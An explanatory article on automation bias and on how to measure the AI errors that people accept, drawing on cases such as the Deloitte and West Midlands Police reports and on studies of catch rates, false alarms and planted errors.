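# Noticing mistakes accepted from automated tools, and the limits of self-report

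## How a tool's mistake gets into finished work and how it can come to light

People sometimes accept wrong output from automated tools. A pilot may follow a faulty warning, or a programmer may merge incorrect code written by an AI agent. Many such mistakes come from what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this bias from aviation and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. It is harder to establish how many wrong outputs people accept, because they cannot report errors they never noticed, and errors that nobody noticed go unrecorded.

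In an invented but ordinary case, an analyst at a housing charity asks a chatbot for a two-page brief on rents. The draft gives last year's average rise as 8.4%, but the national statistics office's figure is 4.8%. She reads the draft, rewrites a clumsy paragraph and sends the brief to her director, who repeats the figure at a meeting with the council. Nothing about 8.4% looks odd, and the council may not check it. If someone there does, the director may hear of the mistake and forget to tell the analyst. If the analyst does find out, she may correct the file without recording that the number came from a chatbot.

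### From the tool's error to the record

The tool makes an error, a person accepts the output, and the error may then be noticed, corrected and recorded, always in that order. Cases drop out at every stage, so the number of errors on record can be far below the number the tool made. An escaped error is one that is still in the work when it passes to someone else.

Relying on a tool can lead to two kinds of error. The analyst made a commission error, which is acting on the tool's wrong output. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* describes a far more dangerous one, relaying CNN's account from unnamed sources. In the spring of 2026, US officials launched an operation to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report written with a chatbot's help had misidentified its cargo as nuclear weapons material. Aircraft were already in the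 air when officials realised the mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, gives the example of medication software that fails to warn of an excessive dose, so a clinician relying on the warning does nothing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that automation bias leads to both kinds of error when the aid is imperfect. Omission errors are probably harder to trace afterwards, because they leave no false sentence for a later reader to find.

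A tool's mistake can be noticed before the work goes out, or much later and somewhere else. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a $290,000 report for the Australian government, which published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, alerted the media to its errors, which included references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). KPMG withdrew a report on agentic AI in June 2026 after several organisations, including UBS and the NHS, said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). Rudge worked in the field the Deloitte report covered, and UBS knew how it was using AI, so both were well placed to recognise the errors. A wrong rent figure in a charity's brief may never reach a reader who can recognise it, and because the famous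 cases all surfaced, they don't show how many errors like that one never did.

A person who notices an error still has to correct it. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

The record of what caused a mistake can be wrong even when everyone agrees that the output was wrong. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisory group a written report on the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group had already advised barring the away fans and wanted the report to help it reconsider. The report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), by the chief inspector of constabulary, lists this first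 among eight inaccuracies in the report. The chief constable told Cooke's inspectors, and then a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026, that the force had used no AI to prepare it. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The chief constable had earlier blamed one individual's Google search, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he acknowledged the use of AI in a letter to MPs, weeks after his first denials. A count of AI mistakes based on his 6 January testimony would have missed this one.

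People can also blame a tool for too many mistakes. Cooke traces only one of the eight inaccuracies, the phantom match, to AI. For the other seven, he describes merged sources and overstated or unsupported claims about events in the Netherlands. A critic who blamed Copilot for all eight would have been wrong about most of them.

### A thousand drafts

An example with invented numbers illustrates how mistakes can go unreported. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts for one worker and 100 of them are wrong, each with a single error. She catches and corrects 40, and the other 60 get into the finished work. Of those 60, 12 are discovered later and she hears about 6. In a survey about mistakes she missed, she mentions 3.

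| What happened (invented figures) | Drafts | Share of the 100 wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| The tool got it wrong | 100 | 100% |
| The worker caught and corrected the error | 40 | 40% |
| The error escaped | 60 | 60% |
| The error surfaced later | 12 | 12% |
| The worker heard of it | 6 | 6% |
| The worker mentioned it in the survey | 3 | 3% |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong, here 40 out of 100. It gives the escaped-error rate directly:

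escaped-error rate = tool's error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06

So 6% of the finished drafts contain a mistake. Someone who had only the survey would estimate 0.3% (3 in 1,000), which is too low by a factor of twenty. That person couldn't correct the next survey by multiplying by twenty, because a worker who let 6 errors through, and heard about and reported half of them, would also mention three. The number of reported errors depends on how many escaped and on how reliably people find them and pass on the news, so nobody can work out either from the count alone.

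A more accurate tool reduces errors in finished work by less if the worker also catches a smaller share of its mistakes. If the tool's error rate fell to 5% and the worker, reassured, stopped catching any mistakes, 5% of drafts would still go out wrong.

The formula also assumes that she corrects everything she catches and introduces no new errors. If she corrects only some of what she catches, the last factor becomes (1 − catch rate × correction rate). *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how US jurisdictions could cut mistakes in food-assistance payments, treats catching and correcting as separate steps. The AI there checks for mistakes rather than making them, but the arithmetic is the same. The simulation assumes that a detectable error has an 80% chance of being flagged and that a reviewer then has an 80% chance of correcting it, which removes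 64% of detectable errors and leaves 36%. When reviewers looked only at what the AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target if either chance was cut to 60%, and 21 did if either was raised to 100%. These chances are assumed, not measured, and the model also includes types of error that the AI cannot detect.

### Who settles what was wrong

Everything in the table depends on knowing that 100 drafts were wrong. That requires ground truth, an independent standard for whether an output is right. For the rent figure, the standard is the statistics office's series. For a reference in a scientific paper, it is whether the cited work exists, which a computer can check in bulk. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a Columbia University team ran this check and found fabricated references in one in every 277 papers indexed in the medical database PubMed in the first seven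 weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A poll of the authors or journals would have missed most of the problem, because the authors had submitted those papers and the journals had published them. However, the check doesn't catch references to real papers that fail to support the claims they are cited for.

The standard must not depend on the person under study. Suppose the worker with the thousand drafts decides for herself which ones were wrong, and names the 40 she caught. Each error she missed is then counted as a correct draft, so the tool's error rate comes out at 4% instead of 10%. Her catch rate comes out at 100%, as it would for any worker, however careless.

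Sometimes there is no standard to check a tool's output against. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) applies AI detectors to applicants' essays. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot meaningfully estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors miss, because they do not know which applicants used AI. The group they count as non-users therefore includes some users, and their results may describe only the AI use that detectors can find.

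Researchers who lack a standard can often make one by planting errors: they insert mistakes on purpose, so that they know the mistakes are there. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All of them pooled caught 93, and the seven that remained were all places where he had deleted information. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses the method to test a tool before trusting its counts. The tool, an AI checker, had flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, of which human researchers confirmed 263. Yet it found only 60% of 90 mistakes inserted as a test, so the papers probably hold more than it reported. (Statistical methods exist for estimating the remainder.)

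A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer marks as wrong, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so his 71 could belong to a discerning reviewer or to one that objects to a great deal. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and marked 10% of correct outputs as wrong. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tested AI models that check medical physics calculations, five recent models each caught 96.7% or more of the planted errors, and none had a false-alarm rate above 4%. In the example of the thousand drafts, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean 90 objections to correct work on top of the 40 real catches, so fewer than a third of the worker's objections would be right.

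The gap between those two studies doesn't show a difference between people and machines, because the tasks and the errors also differed. Most of the planted errors in *MedPhysBench* were large, and size mattered in *EduPanel*, where the experts caught 29% of errors that were off by two rating points and 55% of those off by four. A catch rate depends on the mix of errors, and when errors are planted, someone has chosen that mix. Litvak says nobody knows how his planted errors compare with the ones in real papers.

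### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about a mistake like the analyst's can come from her own account, from her computer or from another person. Self-report is what people say about their own work in surveys, ratings, interviews or error reports. An interaction log is an automatic record of what a person did in a session, such as edits, clicks, prompts and times. It might show that the analyst had the draft open for four minutes and never edited the sentence with the rent figure, but it wouldn't show that the figure was wrong. In an external review, someone who didn't do the work checks the output or the recorded session.

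Cooke's inquiry was an external review that drew on the other kinds where it could. His team held 20 interviews, collected about 200 documents and watched recordings of police and advisory-group meetings. Nobody recorded the force's video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October 2025. The officer who attended had turned his handwritten notes into an email and thrown the notes away. Accounts of the call varied, and without a recording Cooke could not establish what the Dutch police had said.

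### Checking, noticing and knowing

Discussions of human oversight often conflate three questions: whether the person checked, whether they noticed the error, and whether they know if they missed anything. A yes to one is weak evidence for a yes to the next.

Surveys mostly address whether people check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking AI results, 75% said they did so at least sometimes. They meant different things by checking. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, and 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or clashed with what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues note that people who wait for something suspicious won't check an output whose only errors are hard to spot.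 The analyst's 8.4% is an error of this kind, and she could still truthfully tell a survey that she checks whatever looks wrong.

Determining whether a person noticed a mistake requires ground truth. The experts in *EduPanel* let through more than half of the errors planted in the AI's outputs. Their task was to judge those outputs, so the misses can't be attributed to skipping the check.

A person can honestly overestimate how many errors she catches, because she doesn't know about most of the ones she misses. The worker with the thousand drafts remembers 40 errors that she caught and 6 that she later learned she had missed. Judging from those, she catches 40 out of 46, or 87%, when the true figure is 40%. If nobody had told her about the six, she would have no evidence of ever having missed one.

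Memory can add errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, some "remembered" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot can therefore report in good faith that the instruments confirmed his decision when they did not.

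## Automation bias: following a tool against the evidence

To show automation bias, a researcher needs to establish that the person had access to evidence besides the aid's output, and that the aid led her not to use that evidence or to give it too little weight. The analyst with the wrong rent figure had other evidence, because the statistics office publishes its series. Whether the chatbot led her to neglect it depends on what she would have done without one. If she had read 4.8% in the official table and typed 8.4%, that would have been an ordinary slip, which people make with or without an aid.

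Complacency means checking the instruments less often than the task requires, usually because the system has been dependable so far. It overlaps with automation bias, since someone who has stopped checking will also miss evidence that contradicts the aid. But an operator can be complacent without making any error, for example by ignoring the gauges for ten minutes while everything works. Automation bias can also occur without complacency, as when an operator reads a gauge, sees that it contradicts the aid and still does what the aid recommends.

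Algorithm aversion, or distrust of algorithms, leads people to reject correct output. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which fact-checkers who could see a very confident AI's scores still did worse than the AI would have alone.

### What to compare an accepted error with

A count of accepted errors can include mistakes people would have made without the tool, as well as those caused by automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. But the same clinicians might have misread some of those tracings without a computer. If they would have misread 20% of them unaided (an invented figure),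 the computer would account for only 5 of the 25 percentage points.

The cleanest comparison is therefore with people who do the same task on the same cases without the aid. Many medical experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice instead, which gives a larger estimate of the harm. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice (invented figures again). Her score differs by 25 points between correct and wrong advice, but 15 of those points are the benefit of correct advice, and wrong advice leaves her only 10 points worse off than working alone.

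### An aid that was sometimes wrong and gauges that never were

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an aid in a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching a map and a set of gauges. When their aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, they had to press one of two buttons, depending on the waypoint's colour. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the button for that gauge, or a reset button if three went red at once. There were 100 such events.

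Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong or miss things, but that the other instruments were always accurate. At six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt, so a student who relied on prompts would make an omission error. At another six, it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, so a student who followed the recommendation would make a commission error.

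The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for the unaided students. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%). Only one aided student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Skitka gives no commission figure for the unaided group, because students without an aid could not follow one. Her totals still show how both groups handled the 12 events where the aid failed. The middle row below is the total minus the top row.

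| Average correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 71.85 (82%) | 83.03 (94%) |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 11.83 (99%) | 5.64 (47%) |
| All 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Skitka and colleagues report that the students without an aid outperformed those with one. On these figures, that is true of the 12 events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided students did better by five. The unaided students also did much better on those 12 events than on the other 88, so the 12 may have been unusually easy for someone who was watching.

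The abstract of *Automation* attributes the omission errors to having an aid rather than to a general tendency toward complacency. The unaided group's 3% miss rate supports this, because students who were careless by temperament would have missed events in either group. But the aid could have made attentive students complacent, which would produce the same numbers.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the result as a warning about cockpit design. The participants were students who had completed two five-minute practice trials, but professional pilots also made errors with automation when Mosier and colleagues tested them in a simulator.

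### Radiologists, prescribers and physicians

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but no such product was used. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the supposed product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

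| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the first column shows how the radiologists did with correct advice. The results don't show how they would have done alone. The comparison also relies on the mammograms with wrong suggestions being about as easy to rate as the others.

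The figures give a rough idea of how well the radiologists could tell good suggestions from bad. When a suggestion was right, a rating was correct only if it matched, so the inexperienced group's 79.7% accuracy on those mammograms was also the rate at which they followed right suggestions. They misrated 80.2% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, so they may have followed wrong suggestions as often as right ones, though some of those errors may have been their own. The very experienced group followed 82.3% of right suggestions and at most 54.5% of wrong ones, so they could tell the difference some of the time.

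Sánchez warns against reading these numbers as rates for ordinary screening, because 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make and no patient depended on the readings. He also describes an experiment that did include unaided readings, with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. These misses are omission errors, and the researchers had deliberately filled this test set, too, with AI mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports a similar pattern in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support helped them a great deal, but wrong support lowered their accuracy below baseline.

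The evidence on prescribing is thinner. Lyell and colleagues (2017) tested decision-support software for electronic prescribing. According to Nguyen (2024), in *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, the error rate was 86.6% when the software was inaccurate and 58.8% when it was accurate. Her one-sentence summary gives no rate for people who prescribed without the software. The 58.8% error rate with accurate support also suggests that the tasks were very hard or the scoring was strict, so the 28-point difference is a rough indication at best.

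In a more recent trial, the wrong advice came from a chatbot. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

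Physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unmodified-advice group and 76.1% in the planted-error group. These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a physician who reads it. Three of the six cases had no planted error, so if the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about twice the average. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

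Some physicians chose not to consult ChatGPT, but the trial had no comparison group without access to it, so we cannot tell whether the flawed recommendations made physicians perform worse than they would have alone or only deprived them of good help. The trial also had no untrained group. As Sánchez points out, the course may have reduced the effect even though it did not prevent it.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

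None of these experiments shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. To find out, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. The mark was always wrong, and a checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so a teacher could find the fair mark by counting. The 5 was too harsh for about half of the teachers, who saw four correct answers (a fair mark of 8), and too lenient for the rest, who saw one (a fair mark of 2).

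Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points off. When the mark they were shown was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an algorithm. The paper's headline figure, that teachers were 22% further off under the AI label, comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers and puts the effect at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

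When the mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interval around the adjusted estimate runs from −0.63 to 0.41, wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a separate test on both groups together, the label mattered more for harsh marks, so the asymmetry has some support.

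When teachers thought a colleague had made the mistake, they left a gap of nearly 1.4 points. The AI label added 0.2 or 0.3 points, so most of the failure to correct harsh marks had nothing to do with AI. It is also unknown how much of the gap came from seeing the suggested mark of 5, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, and some teachers may simply grade differently from the checklist. Sánchez cites an earlier experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. On this evidence, much of what looks like deference to machines is a readiness to take advice from anyone, and the additional effect of believing it came from a machine is small and varies with the task.

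The teachers' stated opinions of AI did not match what they did. In Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou says that teachers rated the AI less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. The reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers regarding a harsh algorithm as able. But they report that teachers rated the algorithm less able than a colleague whether it was harsh or lenient, and they collected those ratings after the teachers had given their marks. The effect looked largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the researchers advise caution about those differences.

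### When following the tool is the best policy

Nobody can check everything, and a person who follows a tool that is right more often than she is will make fewer mistakes than she would alone, even though she will accept some of the tool's errors. Accepting those errors does not by itself show that she was biased.

Sánchez's review contains good evidence for this objection. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of having two radiologists read each mammogram. The reading workload fell by 44%. The programme found more cancers even though the radiologists presumably followed some wrong prompts.

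Skitka's experiment also supports the objection. A student who never looked at a gauge and carried out every instruction from the aid perfectly would have scored 88 out of 100. The unaided students averaged 83.68, so following the aid blindly would have produced a better score than the average student got without it.

But the students could have done better still, because they knew that the gauges and the map were always right. If they had handled the 12 failures as well as the unaided students did, and kept their score on the other 88 events, they would have averaged about 95. They averaged 88.67, barely more than they would have scored by relying on the aid alone. The results show little sign that the attention needed to watch the gauges put 95 out of reach. The aided students tracked the target no better than the unaided ones, and found the task just as difficult. They also underrated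 the aid. Asked afterwards, they estimated that 82% of its instructions had been correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they had followed two-thirds of the wrong ones.

The charge of bias is harder to prove against Dratsch's radiologists. They had seen ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, and the only other evidence they had was their own reading of the mammogram. An inexperienced radiologist who doubts her own rating may be right to give way to a product with that record. Whether it pays depends on how often the product is wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong suggestions, and she follows them as readily as the inexperienced group did, then

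share of correct ratings = 79.7% × (1 − *e*) + 19.8% × *e*

She gets 62% of ratings right when 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, and 77% when 5% are wrong. Suppose she would get 70% right on her own (an invented figure, since the experiment has no unaided readings). The suggestions would then help her as long as fewer than about 16% were wrong, so the same readiness to follow them would raise her accuracy at 5% and lower it at 30%.

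For the same reason, acceptance rates cannot show whether people rely on a tool too much. Sánchez makes this point about override rates, the share of recommendations that clinicians reject. An override rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept everything uncritically, or that the model is accurate and the cases are easy.

A better test uses cases where the person and the tool disagree. The researcher records each person's answer before and after showing the tool's, then groups the disagreements by something the person could know at the time, such as their own confidence or whether an instrument contradicted the tool. Within each group, the researcher checks whether the person or the tool was right more often. Suppose a radiologist disagreed with the tool in 100 cases where she was confident, and she was right in 60 and the tool in 30 (invented figures). If she switched to the tool's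 answer in most of those cases, she over-relied on it. If the tool was right in 70 of another 100 disagreements where she was unsure, switching was reasonable. The test cases have to reflect the tool's usual error rate, because a test set full of planted errors makes any reliance look like a mistake.

Varying the tool's accuracy is another way to check for automation bias, since a person who relies on the tool sensibly should follow it less as it gets worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, treats matching scrutiny to accuracy as the goal of working with AI.

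The disagreement test misses some automation bias, because asking people for an answer first makes them look at the evidence, and some would otherwise never look. Detecting that bias still takes a group working without the tool. The test is also unnecessary when the person already has a source she knows to be right, as Skitka's students did with their gauges and Goulas's teachers did with a checklist showing four correct answers out of five. A teacher who accepts the checklist but leaves the mark at 5 gains no accuracy by deferring, whether she thinks the mark came from a colleague or a machine.

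## How often reviewers catch errors in AI output

A radiologist who uses an aid still does her own reading, whereas a reviewer judges whether the AI's output, such as a score, figure or draft, is acceptable. The number of errors a reviewer catches depends on both how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily she marks outputs as wrong. Someone who catches 44% of errors but also marks 40% of correct outputs as wrong would do almost as well by flagging outputs at random.

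### Skill and readiness to object

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise, separates skill from readiness to object. It assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Correct outputs arouse varying amounts, spread out in a bell curve. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, and their suspicion levels form a second bell curve of the same width. The reviewer flags any output that arouses more suspicion than some threshold. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

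d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of errors and flags 16% of correct outputs has a d' of about 2. A reviewer who flags correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate has a d' of 0, however many errors she catches.

The experts in *EduPanel* checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Their catch rate was 44% and their false-alarm rate was 10%, which gives a d' of −0.15 − (−1.28), or about 1.1. The recent AI models in *MedPhysBench* had a d' of 3.6 or more, on a test where most of the errors were large. Calculating d' requires a false-alarm rate as well as a catch rate. With hypothetical false-alarm rates, the AI reviewer that caught 71 of Litvak's 100 planted errors would have a d' of 2.2 if it also objected to 5% of sound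 passages, and 0.6 if it objected to half of them.

If the *EduPanel* experts became more suspicious without becoming better judges, they would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, and their d' would stay the same. The table applies their d' to 1,000 outputs, assuming in every column that 50 (5%) are wrong. Only the middle column uses catch and false-alarm rates that the researchers measured.

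| | Reviewer objects rarely | As in *EduPanel* | Reviewer objects readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 18% | 44% | 73% |
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 50) | 9 | 22 | 36 |
| Correct outputs flagged (of 950) | 19 | 95 | 285 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 32% | 19% | 11% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

In the middle column, the reviewer raises 117 flags, of which 22 (19%) are justified. She accepts 883 outputs, of which 28 (about 3%) are wrong. Without a reviewer, 5% would have been wrong, so she catches a bit under half of the errors, but someone has to deal with 95 mistaken flags. By flagging more readily, she can reduce the share of wrong outputs among those she accepts to 2%, but then nearly nine in ten of her flags are mistaken, and whoever receives them may well stop reading them carefully.

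About a quarter of the outputs in the experiment's comparison were planted errors, so roughly 59% of the experts' flags there were justified. Both calculations assume the same expert judgement, so the difference between 59% and 19% comes entirely from how common the errors are. Even 19% may be optimistic for ordinary work, since reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

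### Doubting an output and acting on it

In *EduPanel*, 12 experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, without seeing the AI's scores. Then they saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention having planted errors.

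An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as catching an error, so an expert who gave a planted error a doubtful 3 counted as missing it. The 44% catch rate depends on this cut-off. The researchers also compared ratings without a cut-off and found that a planted error received lower agreement than a correct output 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A d' of 1.1 implies about 79% if the two bell curves have the same width, which is close to the observed 77%.

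The standard for what counted as an error is less solid. One researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's commentary, although the 77% figure barely changed under four other ways of choosing them. The researchers also dropped planted errors when the experts' consensus was unclear or when spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. This made the ground truth more reliable but probably also made the remaining errors easier to catch.

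The experts revised only 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. The researchers conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating, but they don't give a revision rate for the experts who doubted an output. Those experts had little reason to revise their scores, since someone who gives a video a 4 and disagrees with the AI's 1 should keep the 4.

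When AI output stands unless somebody changes it, errors that reviewers notice but don't correct remain in it. If reviewers corrected only half of the errors they caught (a hypothetical share), a 44% catch rate would remove 22% of all errors.

Most research doesn't show how often reviewers doubt an output but accept it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people use AI advice, distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect a decision. People can suspect an answer and still rely on it, or reject it without having found the error. Of the 18 studies in the review's main table, nearly all examined reliance, six examined checking, and two examined suspicion. When a study of reliance finds that people used a wrong answer, it usually cannot show whether they never suspected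 it, suspected it but didn't check, or checked and found nothing.

### Figures from emissions reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is a purer case of review. It reports the experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, on whether extra effort discourages corrections. Crowdworkers saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Above each table was a claim giving the company's emissions for a certain year and category "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures by hand, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made with similar reports.

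Each participant checked ten tables. The first three served to create an impression of the AI, and only the remaining seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven contained an error. The researchers varied three things at random:

| What varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Participants who flagged a figure did or did not have to type in the correct one | When they had to, they flagged fewer figures, accepted more wrong ones and rejected fewer correct ones |
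| The AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Participants could or could not win a bonus for accuracy | No meaningful effect |

The extra typing seems to have made participants less willing to object, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. They caught fewer errors and also raised fewer false alarms, the same shift as from the middle column to the left-hand column of the earlier table. Their overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop* mentions only that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Those are the results that matter if a missed error has serious consequences, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that the extra step reduced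 overall accuracy.

More surprisingly, early impressions made no difference. People who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were about as willing to accept the next one as people who had seen three correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have already had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each figure separately. Three tables may also be too few to build trust. The result is weak evidence about how a reviewer would behave after watching a tool get things right for six months.

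The bonus was only £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee, and it went only to the most accurate tenth of participants. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too low, or that participants may have thought it out of reach. They also suggest that people were already trying as hard as they could, in which case money would not have helped.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results, though the pattern held after adjustment for demographics and time spent.

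This result doesn't show that an organisation should hire sceptics as reviewers, because more than half of the figures in the test were wrong, and a habit of objecting improves accuracy when errors are that common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose sceptics catch 5 percentage points more of the errors than other reviewers and wrongly reject 5 points more of the correct figures. Their accuracy would be 0.7 points higher on the seven tables but 4.5 points lower on output that is 95% correct. They would still let fewer errors through, which may be worth the extra false alarms.

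The experiment had no group that read the tables without seeing an AI's figure, so it can't show how many of the accepted errors people would have made on their own.

### How a steady average hides lost corrections

Researchers planted the errors in these experiments, whereas *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions that AI models had got wrong on their own. The study collected 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, along with factual and reasoning questions. It recruited 416 people online to answer them. These people answered questions with AI help rather than reviewing finished output, but they could still correct the AI by answering correctly where it was wrong.

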